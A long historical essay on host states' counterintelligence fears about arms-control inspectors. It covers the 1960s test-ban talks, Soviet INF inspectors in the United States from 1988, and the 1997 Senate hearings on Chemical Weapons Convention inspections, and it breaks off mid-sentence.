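# Counterintelligence Fears of Foreign Inspectors and the UNSCOM Espionage Revelations

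## What a foreign inspector can learn, and why host states fear it

Arms control inspectors visit another state, the host state, to check that it is keeping an agreement about its weapons. Host states have long worried about these visits, because inspectors who can confirm that a missile is where the treaty allows it to be can also notice much else, and some may have come for that purpose. Host states therefore use counterintelligence, the work of detecting and blocking foreign spying, when they prepare for inspectors. In the best-known case, it became public in 1999 that the United States had used the inspections of UNSCOM, the United Nations commission for disarming Iraq, to eavesdrop on that country. Proposals to inspect AI systems and the chips that run them now raise the same worry.

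Inspection is one part of verification, which *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties are complying. Much of the information comes from a distance. Washington and Moscow get most of what they need from satellites, radars and electronic surveillance outside the other's territory, as Woolf explained to the US Congress in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). Treaties call these "national technical means", and both governments would run them with or without a treaty. An on-site inspection, by contrast, puts people at the place itself for a limited time.

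Treaties resort to on-site inspection because remote monitoring leaves gaps. In July 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, that his own people had shown him overhead photographs of airfields and factories, and that the pictures did not reveal what the factories made. Thompson's report appears in an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Underground explosions posed a similar problem, because seismic signals could not always distinguish them from earthquakes and someone would have to inspect the site. In 1958 scientists from eight countries, East and West, estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on land would give the same seismic signals as a deep nuclear test of about five kilotons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*

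### Who the inspectors are

In a party-on-party inspection, treaty members send their own officials to inspect one another. The United States and Russia inspected each other this way under their nuclear treaties until March 2020, when the pandemic halted the visits. They never resumed, and the last of the treaties, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) describes the expiry as the loss of the final binding framework for transparency between the two arsenals. Other treaties leave inspections to an inspectorate, an international body that employs and sends inspectors on behalf of all the members. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for civilian nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does it for the chemical industry.

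An inspectorate can staff its teams with permanent employees, who are international civil servants, or with inspectors seconded from governments. It borrows from governments because few other employers have people who know how to dismantle a missile programme. A seconded inspector is still employed and paid by their government and will normally return to it, so the host state has reason to wonder whom the inspector is working for.

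International inspection is not clearly safer for a host than inspection by a rival state. A state receiving a rival's officials at least knows whom they work for. A 2020 Defense One article by practitioners openly described the American and Russian teams as "fully supported by national intelligence resources". Each side can also send its own inspectors to the other. A small state inspected by an international body has no such return visit to offer or withhold, and the body may itself rely on the intelligence services of a few large members. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), for example, describes how IAEA inspectors looking for secret nuclear sites receive voluntary tips from national agencies. UNIDIR warned that dependence on one country or a handful could compromise an inspectorate's impartiality. Hosts do have some protection, since most treaties let them object to individual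 inspectors in advance and some let them refuse a whole nationality.

### How secrets leave a site

The simplest way for inspectors to gather information is to look and listen. A team checking one weapon system at a military base may see others. At a chemical factory, inspectors will normally see only lawful production, but the company's competitors would like to know about it.

An inspector's instruments can detect things the eye cannot see. The 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, allowed inspectors to x-ray a missile canister to establish which type was inside. According to UNIDIR, a sharp enough image would also have revealed the missile's design, so the operators set the machine to a resolution too low to show it.

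Inspectors take samples and photographs home. An American plan of 1963 for inspecting suspected nuclear tests called for a physicist to collect rock, which would be checked for crystals deformed by an explosion, and for a helicopter crew to photograph the search area. The host can watch the inspectors collect this material, but it has much less control over what else a laboratory later tests the rock for or what an analyst finds at the edge of a photograph. Similarly, a production log that proves a plant made no banned chemical may also list the plant's customers and yields.

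Interviews are harder for host states to control, because people answering questions tend to explain themselves. An engineer asked why one production line is idle might mention that a faulty part has also stopped the line next door, revealing something about a weapon that no treaty covers.

Equipment that stays after the inspectors leave can also worry the host. In the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, the two sides discussed putting unmanned seismic stations, which the negotiators called "black boxes", on Soviet soil. The state that relies on such a device wants to prevent the host from tampering with it, but a host that cannot open the device has to trust the other side about what is inside.

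Finally, the inspectorate keeps files containing its inspectors' reports and the declarations that treaty members routinely make about the location, number and characteristics of the things a treaty limits. Anyone who could read these files would not need to visit the sites. Inspectors usually have a legal duty of secrecy, but it protects the host only to the extent that they honor it. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on monitoring AI development, Daley (2026) points out that the host also has to consider what an adversary might infer from stored data with future analytical tools as well as today's. This concern applies to any archive.

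### Entitled, incidental and covert

Arguments about inspection and espionage often run together three things that differ a great deal.

- Entitled information is what the treaty gives inspectors a right to know, such as the number of missiles at a declared base.
- Incidental information is whatever else they pick up without trying.
- Covert collection is deliberate spying with the inspection as cover.

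UNIDIR says that inspectors will "inevitably" gather information unrelated to the agreement. A Defense One article counted this among the benefits of inspections, since years of visits had taught each side about the other's quirks, strengths and weaknesses. A host state may not see it as a benefit when inspectors learn its weaknesses.

The risk of covert collection seems greatest with a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another treaty member's request. That member chooses the site, so it could choose one it wants to see for other reasons. UNIDIR acknowledged this danger but found that, up to 2003, such inspections had been rare and no party had abused them.

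In practice the categories are hard to keep apart. Woolf pointed out that checking compliance usually takes narrower and more specific information than an intelligence service wants, but the same measurement can serve both purposes. *Technology and politics*, a 1985 chapter by Allan Krass for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the example of telemetry, the data that a missile radios back during a test flight. The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited a missile's throw-weight (the load it can carry), and telemetry was needed to measure it. The same data help to estimate the missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit but which military planners very much wanted to know.

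An inspector's intent is also hard to judge from outside. An inspector who happens to glance at a radar behaves the same way as one whose defence ministry asked for a look at it. A host that cannot tell them apart can still limit what either one sees. This is the idea behind managed access, the set of rules and techniques for opening a site without giving up its secrets. However, whatever the host hides might have been the evidence inspectors needed. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, treats this trade-off between the benefits and harms of revealing information as one states face whenever they consider an agreement, and argues that better monitoring technology does not always make agreement easier.

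### Spying and inspection in international law

No general treaty says whether states may spy on each other. Chesterman (2006), in *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold War*, pieced together the law from fields that touch on the subject indirectly. In war, a state may send spies and the enemy may punish the ones it catches. In peacetime, most states spy, and they prosecute foreign spies under domestic law, which does not amount to a claim that spying itself violates international law. Entering another state's territory without permission does violate international law. A treaty allows diplomats to find out about conditions in the host country "by all lawful means", and if they go further the usual remedy is to expel them.

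Arms control agreements can go beyond tolerating intelligence collection and protect it. In the ABM Treaty and SALT I, both signed in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to impede verification through deliberate concealment. Chesterman reads these clauses as creating, in effect, a right to collect intelligence on compliance, because each side has a duty not to interfere with the other's collection. A state's freedom to send spies in wartime is weaker, because its enemy is free to stop them.

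The right has limits, but the two sides never agreed on them. It covers only means that accord with international law, a phrase UNIDIR interprets as ruling out espionage. The treaties did not define national technical means. SIPRI quotes a 1979 Soviet article which held that satellite monitoring became unlawful once it went beyond the purposes of the treaty, even though nobody could separate a photograph's use for verification from its use for other purposes.

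Inspectors enter with the host's consent, so the rule against trespass does not apply to them while they keep to their mandate. They also normally have diplomatic privileges to protect them from harassment. These rules suggest that a host that catches an inspector spying can protest and send the person home, but will find it hard to do much more. The host therefore has a strong reason to avoid losing secrets in the first place.

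### The test-ban talks and the number of inspections

The fear of spying inspectors is older than any of these treaties, and Americans have felt it as well as their adversaries. When inspection was proposed for the naval disarmament treaties of the 1920s, Secretary of State Frank Kellogg replied that the United States would not accept supervision by any outside body or inspection by foreign agents. By the late 1950s, however, Washington wanted inspectors in the Soviet Union to make sure that a ban on all nuclear tests covered underground ones, and Moscow objected.

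For three years the United States and the Soviet Union haggled over how many inspections a test ban would allow each year. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Khrushchev renewed the offer, at two or three a year, in a letter of 19 December 1962, apparently believing that an American negotiator had hinted at a figure between two and four. In his reply, published as *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), President Kennedy said that the negotiator had mentioned only eight to ten. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its figure to seven.

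Daley describes each number as a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and neither followed from the science. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

Kennedy took the espionage objection seriously and offered terms. The Soviets could impose any reasonable security measures while the inspectors were travelling, as long as the inspectors could confirm they had reached the right spot and could move freely within a limited area there. He conceded that a suspicious tremor might occur next to a sensitive defence installation and called this "a real problem", but he thought the two governments could work something out.

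On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would no longer accept any inspections. Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* records the exchange that followed. When Harriman repeated the president's assurance that the United States had no espionage in mind, Khrushchev said this reminded him of a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat. Khrushchev answered that it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

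It is difficult to judge how much of this was sincere. Khrushchev also maintained that inspections were unnecessary because each side could detect the other's tests from outside, and he could have been using spying as an excuse to oppose a treaty he disliked. Yet his objections were selective. At the same meeting he still accepted the black boxes, and he proposed that each side post inspectors at the other's railway junctions, airfields and ports to give warning of a surprise attack. When Harriman asked whether missile bases would be included, he said no. That fits what Ambassador Thompson had thought a year earlier, that Khrushchev was "obsessed" with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, and probably cared even more about concealing his relative weakness. If Thompson was right, even an entirely honest inspector could have done damage by revealing how little there was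 to find.

The American plans lend the Soviet fear some support. Under the 1963 scheme, a team of about 20 people would spend roughly six weeks at a site, with several tonnes of equipment and a courier service. They would search an area then estimated at about 500 square kilometres. Most of the suspicious tremors would have come from Soviet Central Asia, which had many earthquakes and was one of the country's most sensitive military regions. SIPRI found no sign that anyone had thoroughly analysed how the Soviet Union could host such a team without exposing unrelated secrets. It attributed part of the American enthusiasm for on-site inspection in general to the hope of picking up "collateral information".

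The negotiators got around the problem by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Ten years later, Harriman told Congress that some American experts had considered three inspections a year enough as a spot check. But he had since seen what each inspection would involve, including the range of the helicopters and the number of holes to be drilled, and he was convinced that the Russians would never have agreed to it.

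## Soviet and Russian missile inspectors in the United States from 1988

Moscow stopped resisting inspection in the 1980s. In April 1987 Soviet negotiators in Geneva proposed a draft of the INF Treaty that included visits to missile sites, and the United States then had to decide how to receive Soviet officers at its own sites. President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. It committed both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nearly 2,700 in total.

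Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* is the official history of the inspections. Harahan was the historian of the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA), which the Defense Department set up in January 1988 to inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors around American ones. Officials from several parts of the government reviewed the text, so it is probably a better guide to procedure than to any security lapses.

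### What the treaty allowed

The Soviet Union could inspect 31 American sites, some in the United States and the rest at bases in Western Europe. Teams of ten had up to 24 hours at each site to count the missiles and launchers and compare the totals with those the Americans had declared. Later teams could watch the destruction of the missiles, confirm that a base had closed, or come back at short notice, at first up to 20 times a year. Inspectors could look inside any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold an item the treaty covered, but had no right to open anything smaller.

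On the evening of 1 July 1988 a Soviet airliner landed at Travis Air Force Base in California. Harahan, whose figures come from the agency that met the plane, counts 72 inspectors, of whom 50 formed five teams bound for sites in California, Arizona, Utah and Colorado, and 22 went to the town of Magna, Utah. Press accounts give different numbers. The Los Angeles Times, in *The Nation* (1988), counted 70 across six sites, and Lifflander (2012), in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, wrote that thirty moved to Utah in June. Lifflander's figure may come from the treaty, which allowed at most thirty inspectors at Magna.

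### The watch at the gates of Magna

The treaty let each side keep a resident team of inspectors outside one missile factory, day and night, for up to 13 years. The 22 Soviet inspectors at Magna, led by Colonel Anatoly Samarin, watched Hercules Plant No. 1, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. They were there to check that no more of these motors left the plant.

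The inspectors could not enter the plant, where Hercules was still making other rocket motors. The company put a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around the 185 acres used for the Pershing work, and the inspectors could patrol it. Between 400 and 500 vehicles a week went in and out. Any vehicle big enough to carry the first stage of a Pershing II had to leave by a single road, where the inspectors could stop and measure it.

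The Magna inspectors lived in an apartment complex in Salt Lake City, which gave them more time to observe and more chances to meet people than a team visiting a missile base, which left within a day. OSIA and Hercules trained every employee, including senior managers, in the treaty and security precautions. OSIA's director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, told the local press that American escorts would always accompany the inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more".

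### How the Americans protected their sites

The protective measures began on 7 April 1988, when OSIA started staging mock inspections at all 31 American sites. Two of Lajoie's colonels recommended a delay because some team leaders were unavailable, but he refused. American officers played the Soviet team, spoke Russian and usually went over the whole site twice. The rehearsals also tested security arrangements and let base staff make their mistakes before real inspectors arrived.

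Each government then had to give the other the names of up to 200 inspectors for the short visits, 200 for the factory watch and 200 aircrew. The lists were due within a day of the treaty taking effect, and inspections could not start for another month, so American counterintelligence had some time to look into the people on them.

A Soviet team could enter the United States only through Washington or, in the San Francisco area, Travis. The Soviet government had to announce the inspectors' names and arrival time 16 hours ahead. After the team landed and its leader named the site to be inspected, the Americans had nine hours to take the team there in their own aircraft and buses. The nine-hour limit prevented the Americans from stalling for days, but it also left staff at the site a few hours to put sensitive work out of sight.

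Escorts stayed with the inspectors from the airport onwards. The treaty left the inspectors' movements to the escorts' discretion during the journey, at the hotel and at the site.

At talks in Moscow in March 1988, the two sides also agreed that inspectors could carry a notebook, paper, something to write with, a torch and a hand-held compass, along with standard equipment for photographing, weighing and measuring. A short, fixed list makes an unauthorised device easier to spot. As later treaties brought more complicated instruments, the United States set up a Technical Equipment Inspection Program, whose specialists checked that each item foreign teams brought complied with the treaty, was safe to operate and posed no serious national security concern. By 1999 the program had handled equipment for inspections under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range missiles, and under the Chemical Weapons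 Convention, as well as for Open Skies observation flights.

These measures did much to control where inspectors went and what they recorded, but they could not stop an experienced missile officer from remembering what he saw along the way.

### What the FBI and the Senate feared

The FBI had a role in OSIA from the start, because the FBI director chose OSIA's deputy director for counterintelligence. The Los Angeles Times, in *Increase in Espionage Feared*, quoted an unnamed senior official on a visit by ten inspectors to a General Dynamics plant in San Diego that had once made cruise missile launchers. He expected all ten to be among the best agents of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, and said the Russians would steal anything that was not nailed down or hidden. The general in charge of the Soviet inspectors described them as mostly senior missile officers with an average age of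 a little over 40. Both men had reasons to present the inspectors as they did, and a career missile officer could also have been collecting intelligence.

The FBI officials who spoke on the record were more worried about the general thaw between the two countries. In 1986 the United States had expelled 13 diplomats from the Soviet consulate in San Francisco and permanently cut its staff from 41 to 26. James Geer, who headed the FBI's intelligence division, expected Moscow to make up the loss through visiting delegations, students and the intelligence services of its East European allies. Inspection teams were watched much more closely than most other visiting delegations.

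The FBI had about 1,000 agents in California, roughly a quarter of them in counterintelligence, and one of its specialists in San Francisco said the effort there had increased. The warnings continued after the Cold War eased. In *Counterintelligence Challenges in a Changing World*, Sessions (1991), then FBI director, wrote that most Americans were wrong to think foreign intelligence activity was declining. These officials were defending their own programmes, so their warnings should be treated somewhat sceptically. According to a CIA booklet described by the Los Angeles Times, about 90 per cent of the Western technical material that Soviet services obtained in the late 1970s and early 1980s was unclassified, so Moscow had easier ways to get most of it than sending an inspector.

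The Senate Intelligence Committee held 15 closed hearings before the Senate voted on the treaty. The hearings included testimony from counterintelligence experts on the threat from Soviet inspectors in the United States and the threat to American inspectors in the Soviet Union, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1989). The committee also wrote a 350-page classified report that covered the security implications of Soviet inspections and of the factory watch. However, the funding it publicly took credit for securing was for more American intelligence collection to monitor Soviet compliance.

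No case of a Soviet inspector caught spying in the United States seems to have become public. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's list of espionage cases from 1987 and 1988 includes no inspector, but it covers only the first six months of inspections. At least 17 Americans had come under suspicion in those cases. Most were serving in the military or worked for the Defense Department, and most had volunteered to help a foreign government. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that nobody had complained of inspections compromising security, but he was defending a policy he had helped to make. The absence of known cases is decent evidence against clumsy or large-scale spying, but much weaker evidence that inspectors learned nothing useful, since an officer who observes a base and reports his impressions at home leaves little for a prosecutor to find.

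### The Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program

The 1988 rehearsals prepared 31 sites for inspection under one treaty, but later agreements would open many more to inspection, including private factories that had never dealt with foreign inspectors. In 1990 the Defense Department founded the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program, led by OSIA, to help facilities prepare. Its members included other defence agencies, the Energy and Commerce Departments, the CIA and the FBI. The Energy Department had a direct interest because many of its own facilities might be inspected.

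The programme assesses facilities, trains their staff and sends specialists to help them plan. A factory manager learns before a visit what a treaty entitles inspectors to see and which secrets are nearby, which is the starting point for managed access.

The rules in the Department of Defense's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009), an internal instruction, spread the work across the department:

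- The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which had replaced OSIA, leads the programme. It recruits and trains the assistance teams, analyses threats specific to arms control and provides counterintelligence support.
- The National Security Agency helps to protect information systems and operations.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency supplies intelligence, including analyses of technology transfer, published literature and imagery.
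- The Defense Security Service advises contractors.

The instruction makes the heads of the department's component organisations responsible for security plans at any facility involved in arms control. The plans must take the treaties into account and be cost-effective. Assistance teams come on request, so the arrangement depends partly on managers recognising a problem. The department must also include this work in its existing security and counterintelligence programmes, which should make it less likely that inspectors arrive at a site that hasn't planned for them.

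### Did reciprocity make the risk acceptable?

American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, on the same day that Samarin's team reached Magna. Supporters of the treaty could therefore argue that the United States was accepting a risk it also imposed on the Soviet Union. Harahan says Washington offered the Hercules plant "for reasons of reciprocity". The Soviet post there depended on the American one, because both teams would lose their right to stay if, after the second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling missiles that resembled the banned ones.

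The bargain favoured the Americans. The Votkinsk factory had assembled the SS-20, the most important of the banned Soviet missiles, and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. To tell them apart, American inspectors could scan the missile canisters leaving the plant and, eight times a year, have one opened. This let them examine some of the newest missiles in the Soviet arsenal. The Soviet inspectors in Utah measured trucks. American teams also had 130 sites to visit elsewhere. Lajoie said after the first summer that the United States now knew more about Soviet forces.

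Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee seem to have weighed the matter similarly. In May 1988 the committee's chairman and vice-chairman wanted to delay the Senate's vote until the two governments resolved a dispute over inspections, the Los Angeles Times reported in *INF Treaty in Trouble*. Although it had heard the warnings about Soviet inspectors, the committee pressed for stronger American rights to examine SS-25s leaving Votkinsk. It later spent more than two years on the monitoring and counterintelligence issues raised by two nuclear test treaties. The committee concluded that the cooperative monitoring and inspections negotiated with Moscow had helped improve American monitoring significantly.

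Reciprocity also discouraged abuse, since either side could answer harassment or spying in kind. But one side could still lose more than the other under equal inspection rights. If a Soviet inspector had learned something valuable about a rocket motor at Magna, knowledge gained at Votkinsk would have compensated the United States without restoring the secret. A government that sends inspectors also exposes its own people to foreign intelligence services. Lifflander reports at least half a dozen marriages from the Votkinsk mission, where the Soviet Defence Ministry had hired young women with language degrees to work alongside mostly male American teams. He presents these as a happy result of the treaty, and nothing in his account suggests espionage, but it is the job of counterintelligence officers to worry about such ties.

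Moscow had similar grounds for suspicion. Like Lajoie, several of the American inspectors and escorts had been military attachés in the Soviet Union, and the Defense Intelligence College ran their training courses. The reciprocity argument is fairly strong for the INF Treaty because Washington wanted the inspections, had more to learn from them and kept the Soviet team outside the one working factory it monitored. The argument would be much weaker for a country that had a lot to hide and less to learn from inspections.

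### After New START

The INF inspection rights ended in 2001, but START had by then introduced inspections of long-range missiles, and New START continued them. In July 2026, DTRA's web page *On-Site Inspection & Building Capacity Directorate* still listed escorting Russian teams around American strategic sites among the agency's tasks, although New START had expired and there were no such teams to escort.

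When the treaty expired, the two sides reportedly had an informal understanding that neither would do anything drastic for six months while they talked, according to *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026). The six months passed without a new agreement. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's limits, Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and no dialogue was under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

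The American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such a statement doesn't give anyone the right to enter a missile base. Even Russia's offer to keep New START's limits would not by itself have brought the inspectors back, since their visits had stopped almost six years before the limits lapsed.

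## The Chemical Weapons Convention: the 1997 Senate hearings and the 1998 law

The Soviet teams of 1988 came from a known rival, and the United States could send its own officers in return. By contrast, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production, possession and use of poison gas, work for the OPCW in The Hague and can come from almost any member state. Many of the places they visit are privately owned factories. Challenge inspections can reach any site in a member state, even one that has nothing to do with chemicals.

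The U.S. government had wanted strict inspections. President Reagan's administration proposed the treaty in 1984, and President Bush signed it in January 1993. By April 1997 the Senate had only days left to decide, because the treaty would take effect on 29 April with or without the United States. The record of the last hearings, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), is probably the fullest public account of American fears about foreign inspectors.

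### Recruiting an inspector

Edward O'Malley had run the FBI's counterintelligence work and then spent about ten years in industry, including a period protecting trade secrets at IBM. On 17 April he told the senators how he would steal from an American company if he were a foreign intelligence officer. He would recruit an inspector rather than go to the trouble of recruiting an employee, because the treaty already allowed inspectors to interview a company's staff, read its records, have photographs taken and collect samples. If his government wanted information about chemical weapons, he would concentrate on the inspectors stationed in The Hague. He said that most Americans who betrayed their country had done it for money, and that trade secrets were valuable enough for a foreign service to pay an inspector handsomely.

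O'Malley could point to real economic espionage. In the late 1980s IBM learned that French intelligence had recruited staff at its French subsidiary and passed their information to French companies. After the FBI set up a programme against economic espionage in 1994, its caseload rose from 400 to 800 within a year. But none of these examples involved an arms control inspector, and the IBM spies were the kind of employees he said he would no longer bother to recruit.

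O'Malley also saw a legal problem. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, federal prosecutors could act on the theft of a trade secret only if its owner had taken reasonable measures to protect it. The Convention would require owners to show such secrets to inspectors, and he wanted Congress to clear up the confusion.

William Odom, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, expected foreign intelligence services to recruit inspectors gradually. The first inspectors might have no links to any intelligence service, he thought, but once they found that they could walk around American plants, foreign services would offer them extra pay for a little technology collection and give them sophisticated covert devices. The KGB had penetrated the CIA, so Odom saw no reason to think the OPCW would be safe. His scenario was plausible, since eavesdropping through UNSCOM's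 inspections in Iraq was already under way, with American help.

Senator John Kerry, who supported the treaty, replied that the United States could turn away any inspector it distrusted. O'Malley thought this would be much harder than it sounded. Counterintelligence officers might identify a foreign intelligence officer, but they would have far more trouble identifying a chemical engineer whom that officer had secretly recruited. He recalled serving on a NATO committee of counterintelligence chiefs. Everyone connected with it had passed security vetting, yet one of its discussions appeared in a Bulgarian newspaper. An FBI officer assigned to the committee then found that a secretary in its own secretariat, a British national, was an East German agent.

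### Lehman's reply

Ronald Lehman, a former director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, accepted that the danger was real but did not think it was the main one, and he had seen no study that ranked inspectors as the biggest risk. A disloyal employee could do tremendous damage from inside, while an inspector would be escorted and bound by rules. While preparing for the treaty, he had heard officials say it would be dangerous to let an inspector visit a certain place. When he asked what kept a spy from going there already, the answer was surprisingly often "Nothing". The comparison did not persuade O'Malley, because a foreign intelligence service often finds its disloyal employee by first sending people in to get to know the staff.

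Lehman's more important claim was that protecting secrets and checking compliance were not a zero-sum game. Many government studies and trial inspections had found measures that improved one without weakening the other too much. Reagan's negotiators had described their aim as inspection "any time, anywhere", but Lehman said that the president's written instructions had also required them from the start to protect national security and company secrets. The result was managed access. Lehman had helped to shape the treaty and had reason to think well of it, and he gave the committee few details of the trials.

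Some opponents argued instead that the inspections would be too weak. Porter Goss, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, cited a 1993 intelligence estimate that managed access would help a determined cheat. Kerry complained of a catch-22, in which critics called the inspections both too weak and too intrusive. Odom avoided this contradiction by objecting to inspections altogether. He said he would vote for the treaty without them, since he expected them to burden American companies without stopping the countries that really wanted chemical weapons.

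### What companies stood to lose

Two days earlier, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had heard testimony from businesses. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Houston firm that made specialty chemicals, gave the clearest account of what an inspector could learn. Large producers of a chemical such as ethylene compete on the size and location of their plants, and anyone can license their processes or look them up. Dixie made small batches by methods it had developed itself and did not sell. An inspector who watched one of its reactors would learn the temperature, pressure, catalyst, ingredients and reaction time, and Dixie would lose its secret. The company was open to inspection only because it produced ordinary organic chemicals in quantity, though it made nothing on the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals.

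William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official responsible for the treaty, answered that a plant like Dixie's would face no inspections for at least three years. He said that before any visit, his department would ask the company what it wanted to keep from view and draw up an agreement with the OPCW that put those things off limits. Senator Joseph Biden said that inspectors would visit about 20 of the couple of thousand such plants each year, so Johnson had little more chance of an inspection than of winning the lottery.

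The Chemical Manufacturers Association supported the treaty. The industry had tested the inspection procedures in seven full trials, according to a speech in the Congressional Record (1997). The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, objected that the association represented only 191 companies while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. The administration counted about 2,000 sites, more than 90 per cent of which would only have to complete a short form.

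Letters from Sterling Chemicals executives appeared on both sides of the debate. One witness read out a letter from the company's president, Robert Roten, who considered it unacceptable to give a foreign team almost unlimited access to its processes. The association's president then pointed out that another senior Sterling executive, Virgil Waggoner, had signed a letter the day before supporting the treaty.

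The large producers expected to receive most of the inspections, so the association's support is fairly good evidence that they thought they could protect themselves. It is weaker evidence about a company like Dixie, which had little to sell apart from its know-how.

### What soil from outside a plant revealed

The most specific evidence came from Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who had been an assistant director of the arms control agency under Reagan. She told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that using inspections for espionage was "easy, effective, and all-but-impossible to detect". To support this, she quoted at length from a paper by Ray McGuire, a Livermore chemist, on mock inspections the US government had conducted.

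In one early trial, a team collected soil and water from within a few metres of buildings where a plant made rocket propellant, but took nothing from inside. Livermore's chemists could easily tell from the samples that the site produced rocket propellant, and usually whether it was for strategic or tactical missiles. They could not work out exact recipes, but they identified key ingredients of some classified propellants, including the oxidisers, the energetic binders and the additives that control how fast the propellant burns.

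The team collected samples three more times, once by wiping surfaces and machinery inside buildings and twice by taking soil and waste water from just outside. The chemists added gamma-ray spectroscopy, which detects radioactive materials. They could tell what materials the sites were processing and some details of how. According to McGuire, all of these trials disclosed classified information.

McGuire added, however, that each of these results had required a combination of analytical methods, many of which would not be part of an inspection under the Convention. The inspectors' main instrument is a gas chromatograph/mass spectrometer, which separates the compounds in a sample and identifies them. The treaty's negotiators had limited the library of compounds that inspectors could look for. They had also tried to keep samples at the site unless analysis there left a question unresolved.

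Two trials at commercial chemical plants came closer to a real inspection because they needed only that one type of instrument. At the first plant, the chemists could detect a chemical batch at least three weeks after production had ended, which McGuire thought might not be worth much to a competitor. At the second, soil and water from outside the buildings revealed the product, its intermediate chemicals and the reducing agents, information McGuire considered commercially valuable.

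Much of the detail remained classified, so outsiders could not check it, and Bailey chose the passages to support her argument. But a factory quite plausibly leaves traces of its work in the ground and the drains. The trials showed what a well-equipped laboratory could learn from unrestricted analysis. Lehman was describing what inspectors could learn under restrictions, so he and Bailey disagreed mostly about whether the restrictions would hold.

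Bailey said preparation might be futile against a determined spy. Research at Livermore had shown that even thorough cleaning left residue in inspectors' instruments, which someone could analyse later. To prevent this, a company would have to buy and keep the contaminated parts, at a cost of about $15,000 per inspection. A dishonest inspector could also ignore the official samples and wipe a surface with a handkerchief, or collect air in a vial disguised as a ballpoint pen.

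### The Senate's conditions

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26 and attached 28 conditions. The eighteenth condition required the president to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad (U.S. Senate, 1997). President Clinton gave Congress that certification. Supporters of the treaty also defended the condition, and one described it in the floor debate as a way to reduce the risk of industrial espionage.

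The ban fits the results of the propellant trials fairly well, because those results depended on combining several methods, which a travelling team mostly cannot do without a full laboratory. It does not stop material from leaving as residue in an instrument or in a hidden vial, and it does not help at a plant where the inspectors' standard equipment is enough to reveal the process.

Another condition required the United States to withhold half of its annual OPCW dues if an OPCW employee wilfully disclosed an American company's confidential information and caused the company a loss. The United States would still pay in full if the OPCW lifted the employee's immunity from prosecution or the company was satisfied in some other way.

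The Senate struck a proposed condition that would have barred all inspectors from certain countries. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record, Senator Edward Kennedy had argued that the treaty already allowed the United States to reject any inspector it did not trust.

### The Implementation Act of 1998

In October 1998, Congress passed the law that put the treaty into effect in the United States. Section 6723 of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title requires an FBI special agent to accompany each visit by an OPCW team. It also bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from taking part. This addressed a fear in Roten's letter that they would use the visit to look for violations of their own rules.

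In 1999 Congress provided for the FBI to recover up to $2 million over two years for the costs of the escort requirement. In October 2000 it dropped the requirement for plants that destroy American chemical weapons. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, an article by the chemical weapons specialist Amy Smithson published in Issues in Science and Technology in early 1998, noted that OPCW inspectors were monitoring such plants continuously. Keeping the rule would probably have meant posting FBI agents there permanently. The exception meant that the inspectors who stayed longest in the United States no longer had to have an FBI escort, although other federal employees still accompanied them.

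When deciding whether to reject an inspector, the president must give great weight to a reasonable belief that the person:

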